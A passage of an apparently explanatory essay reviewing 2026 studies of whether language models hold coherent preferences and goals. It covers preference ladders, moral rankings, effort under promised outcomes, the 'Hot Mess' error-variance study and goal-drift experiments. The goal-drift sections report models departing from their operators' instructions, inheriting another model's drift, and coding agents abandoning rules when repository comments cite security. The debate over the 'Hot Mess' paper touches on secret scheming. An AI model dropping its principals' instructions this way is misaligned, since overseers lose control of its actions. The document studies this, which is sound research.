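They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a ladder of seven rungs. They checked the ladders with GPT-5.5 and kept 100. They then paired each rung with the same 30 outcomes from outside its ladder, 20 times each. As the rungs improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over a given outside outcome. The table shows how often this held.

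| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time. But a model might still prefer the good well to the fair one, the fair well to the library, and the library to the good well, which is a cycle like the academic's. Larger models were not always more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning improved coherence in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less coherent.

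The test is harsh because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. GLM-4.5 Base failed nine times in ten although its choices closely followed a steady trend. But the test is also lenient, because a model passes if its choices do not change at all from the bottom rung to the top. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed 80.1 per cent of the time, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend only 58 per cent of the time, so at least 22 per cent of its results were passes without a significant trend. Some of these passes may be sensible, since someone who would rather save a child's life than get any of seven wells should choose the child every time.

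Ajayi and colleagues also found that, on about 95 per cent of ladders, a rung's position helped to predict choices they had held back. The models' preferences therefore extend to new cases, but not reliably enough for an observer to trust the ranking in any particular case.

### Moral rankings

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested transitivity in five models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and said which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairs of principles. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets, making 60 in all.

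In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer in every pair. Random answers would form a ranking only about once in 416 tries, because there are 2<sup>21</sup> ways to answer 21 questions but only 5,040 ways to rank seven principles. The rankings were often weak. When Wasson and colleagues required the model to give each favoured answer a probability of at least 90 per cent, only eight sets still passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. They also considered whether a model might have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

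Swapping the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or where it was inconsistent, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad. The descriptions themselves were the same, so the difference could not come from what Grok valued.

Researchers often deal with this problem by averaging over both orders. But averaging can produce a ranking that the model never followed. Suppose a model gives these probabilities when comparing three wrongs:

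| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B is worse than C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A is worse than C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the original order, the model treats A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. In the reversed order, all three judgments reverse. Yet the averages rank A as worst, then B, then C. Similarly, in Wasson and colleagues' data, four of the five models had a consistent ranking after averaging, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Fitted utilities also combine answers from both orders, so a consistent utility function may hide choices that depend on the layout of the question.

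Models choose much more consistently when they can compare options by numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk. But moving an option to a different place on the list, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These changes mostly affected the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so they altered the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

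### From answers to actions

Consistent answers may still be a poor guide to what a model does. In Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues' *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), most models split money equally in simple games, but became more self-interested when the prompt hid the social setting. In a simulated job search, where they had to accept an offer or wait for a better one, their decisions were harder to explain by any stable preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to single questions with their choices in strategic games. When answering the questions, the models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games.

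Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus) work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and political policies. Most outcomes involved saving lives, such as those of 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a certain religion. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices and almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

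The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which weren't told what the sponsor had promised, judged which piece was better.

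In further comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompt in other ways, by asking the model to make a special effort, telling it that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" at the task, or attaching a harmful outcome to winning. The percentages below exclude ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the version named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
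| Request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but asking for effort improved it in 25. More than half of the comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes were ties, but the other 3,865 would probably have revealed a large effect.

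Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations. The models could do better, since they did so when asked for effort. The judges could tell good work from bad, and the pieces they favoured in that comparison were longer and used a richer vocabulary. The preferences were not too weak, because the win rate did not reliably rise with the gap between the two utilities. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost.

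### Missing desire or disbelief

The value of extra effort to an agent depends on both how much the agent wants the outcome and how much the effort improves the chance of getting it. If a model did not believe the sponsor's promise at all, it could want to save the pandas and still have no reason to write a better essay. Similarly, Peter, who is in prison, has no use for a cello teacher who he thinks will never be let in.

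Zhou and Ackerman found that even an offer to save 1,000 people did not produce better work than offering no outcome. This counts against another possible explanation, that both outcomes were good enough to justify full effort. Even the low-ranked outcomes often involved saving a life. Suppose trying harder raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers the model's utility by 1 unit. If saving one person adds 20 units, trying harder has an expected benefit of 2 units, which exceeds the 1 unit lost. Saving 1,000 people would make the benefit at least as large. Either outcome should then have produced better work than no outcome.

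The harmful outcomes help test whether the models ignored or disbelieved the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before judging. The remaining work was worse than when the prompt mentioned no outcome, so what the sponsor would fund did affect the models' writing. Models that wanted to prevent harm but thought the sponsor was fictional would have had no reason to write badly.

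This is evidence against complete disbelief, but it isn't decisive. Training may have made models write less, or less well, whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, even if they don't expect the harm to happen. The harmful outcomes also didn't come from the models' own rankings, so the result doesn't show that low fitted utility reduces effort.

A better experiment would measure belief separately. Researchers could ask each model how likely the sponsor is to pay, vary the evidence for the promise, and see whether the quality of the model's work changes. They could also give the model tools that produce the outcome directly, so it doesn't have to trust a sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman report that a similar study by Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences affected their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed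 tasks. This suggests that a preference can influence what a model recommends without making it work harder.

If the models did believe the promise, Finlay's account implies that they did not want the outcomes, because wanting an end partly consists in being motivated to take the means to it. Someone who says he would love to save the pandas, but never does anything he believes would help, is much like Peter before he went to prison. The models may still have wanted something else, such as to do what users ask. That would explain why they did better work when the user asked for it, and why they stated a preference when a user demanded one.

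### Errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

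Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

Suppose a program has to pass a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A model whose programs pass nine times in ten has an average score of 0.9, a squared bias of 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9. A model whose programs pass once in ten has the same variance but a squared bias of 0.81, so its error-incoherence is only 0.1. With a single pass-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes more often counts as more incoherent.

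Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed real software, and answered questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the probability the model assigned to each answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

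Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more. This makes the questions' difficulty a less likely explanation, although a model may also reason for longer when it is already confused.

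Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models made less variable errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed the same or rose. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions.

### Why variable errors do not show that a goal is missing

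Varied errors don't show that someone lacks a goal. A burglar who tries ten times to open a safe, and fails in a different way each time, still wants to open it. His errors vary because he doesn't know the combination. Consistent errors don't show that someone has the wrong goal, either. A boy who always writes "recieve" has a consistent bias, but he isn't trying to misspell the word.

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error came from variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. On that interpretation, the larger models had learned the objective better, even though they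 were more "incoherent".

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have almost no error, but nearly all of that error would come from variance. Such a model could still be very good at pursuing a goal that people would not want it to have. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best and give no basis for predictions about superintelligent systems.

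Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replies that such a model would still be less worrying than one with consistent errors. If it pursued a goal that its developers had not trained into it, that goal would vary between copies and over time. He adds that secret scheming for a particular result would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing that result. He also expects measured trends to be better than thought experiments at predicting how future systems will fail.

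His reply is somewhat persuasive for repeated attempts at the same task, but variance between attempts does not measure whether a model sticks to one aim *within* an attempt. Suppose a trading program picked one of ten people at random each morning and spent the day moving money to that person. Its results would vary greatly from day to day, but anyone who watched it until noon could predict what it would do that afternoon. Attributing a goal to it would be as useful as attributing one to Hortense on a Monday.

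In a reply to RobertM's post, Hägele and colleagues agree that the word "coherence" caused confusion. They say they measured whether errors were consistent between attempts, not whether errors within one attempt were related. They later replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in the paper. Their revised blog post describes the link between longer tasks and more variable errors as their most robust finding, and says only that the effect of model size is inconsistent. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer tasks, but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. An observer would need to separate these before drawing any conclusion about goals, for example by distinguishing an agent that overlooks a wall from one that loses interest in reaching the other side.

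### Goal drift

Studies of goal drift come closer to testing whether an agent keeps one aim, because they follow it through a long task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund that Arike and colleagues had designed in 2025. The instructions told the model to maximise profit. Over 30 steps, it then received news and messages urging it to invest in companies with low emissions, although the simulation made these less profitable. Menon and colleagues measured drift at each step as

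Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget.

If the model has invested all its money, drift is the share in the wrong companies. With 80 per cent in profitable companies and 20 per cent in green ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted. But when the newer models took over a fund from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved even further from the goal. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to maximising profit. Every model still had instructions to maximise profit, but these now came with a long record of decisions that served a different aim.

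Menon and colleagues also told models to reduce emissions as a sub-goal, then switch to maximising profit after a certain point. The newer models usually recognised when to switch. In a harder version, the newer models again took over from GPT-4o-mini, this time ten steps after the switch. When the sub-goal had lasted 32 steps, most of them put new money into profitable companies but did not sell the green shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps.

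This looks like means-end inconsistency, since the models identified the goal but neglected an obvious means to it. They resemble the woman who keeps going to Portuguese lessons after her firm has cancelled the posting. But they may have misunderstood what the goal required. In another test, GPT-5-mini did much better when the instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including shares it already held. A clearer instruction could help a model that was pursuing profit but had overlooked the old shares, so the failure to sell them is weak evidence that its aim had changed.

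In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the instruction to maximise profit with one to minimise emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximising profit, while Sonnet with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched. Menon and colleagues count keeping the old goal as drift, because the model departs from its current instructions. It could equally be a sign of stability, since an agent with a firmly held goal would also keep it when its instructions changed. One could test whether Qwen had a goal of its own or had just missed the edit by pointing out the new instruction and seeing whether it switched.

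The newest models in these experiments came out in 2025, and most results come from ten runs per model. Menon and colleagues also found that the effect of inheriting another model's decisions depended heavily on the setting. In their second simulation, an emergency room, models were instructed to treat insured patients first, and the pressure came from patients with more serious conditions.

A model that departs from an instruction may be following an aim it already had. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests of three models that had to follow a rule while writing software. The models readily abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. Violations tended to increase over time, especially when comments in the code repeatedly included reasons to break the rule.

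An observer who supposes that the model cares about security can predict which instructions it will drop, and that someone could make it drop others by inventing a security risk. If the model dropped instructions at random, there would be little reason to attribute any goal to it. This predictability is also better evidence of a goal than a ranking that has no effect on the model's work. But the study only partly examined the causes of drift. Training may have taught the models to react to certain words in a comment, whether or not the change makes the software safer. Researchers could check this by offering two fixes, one that mentions security but does nothing, and one that closes a real security gap without using the word.
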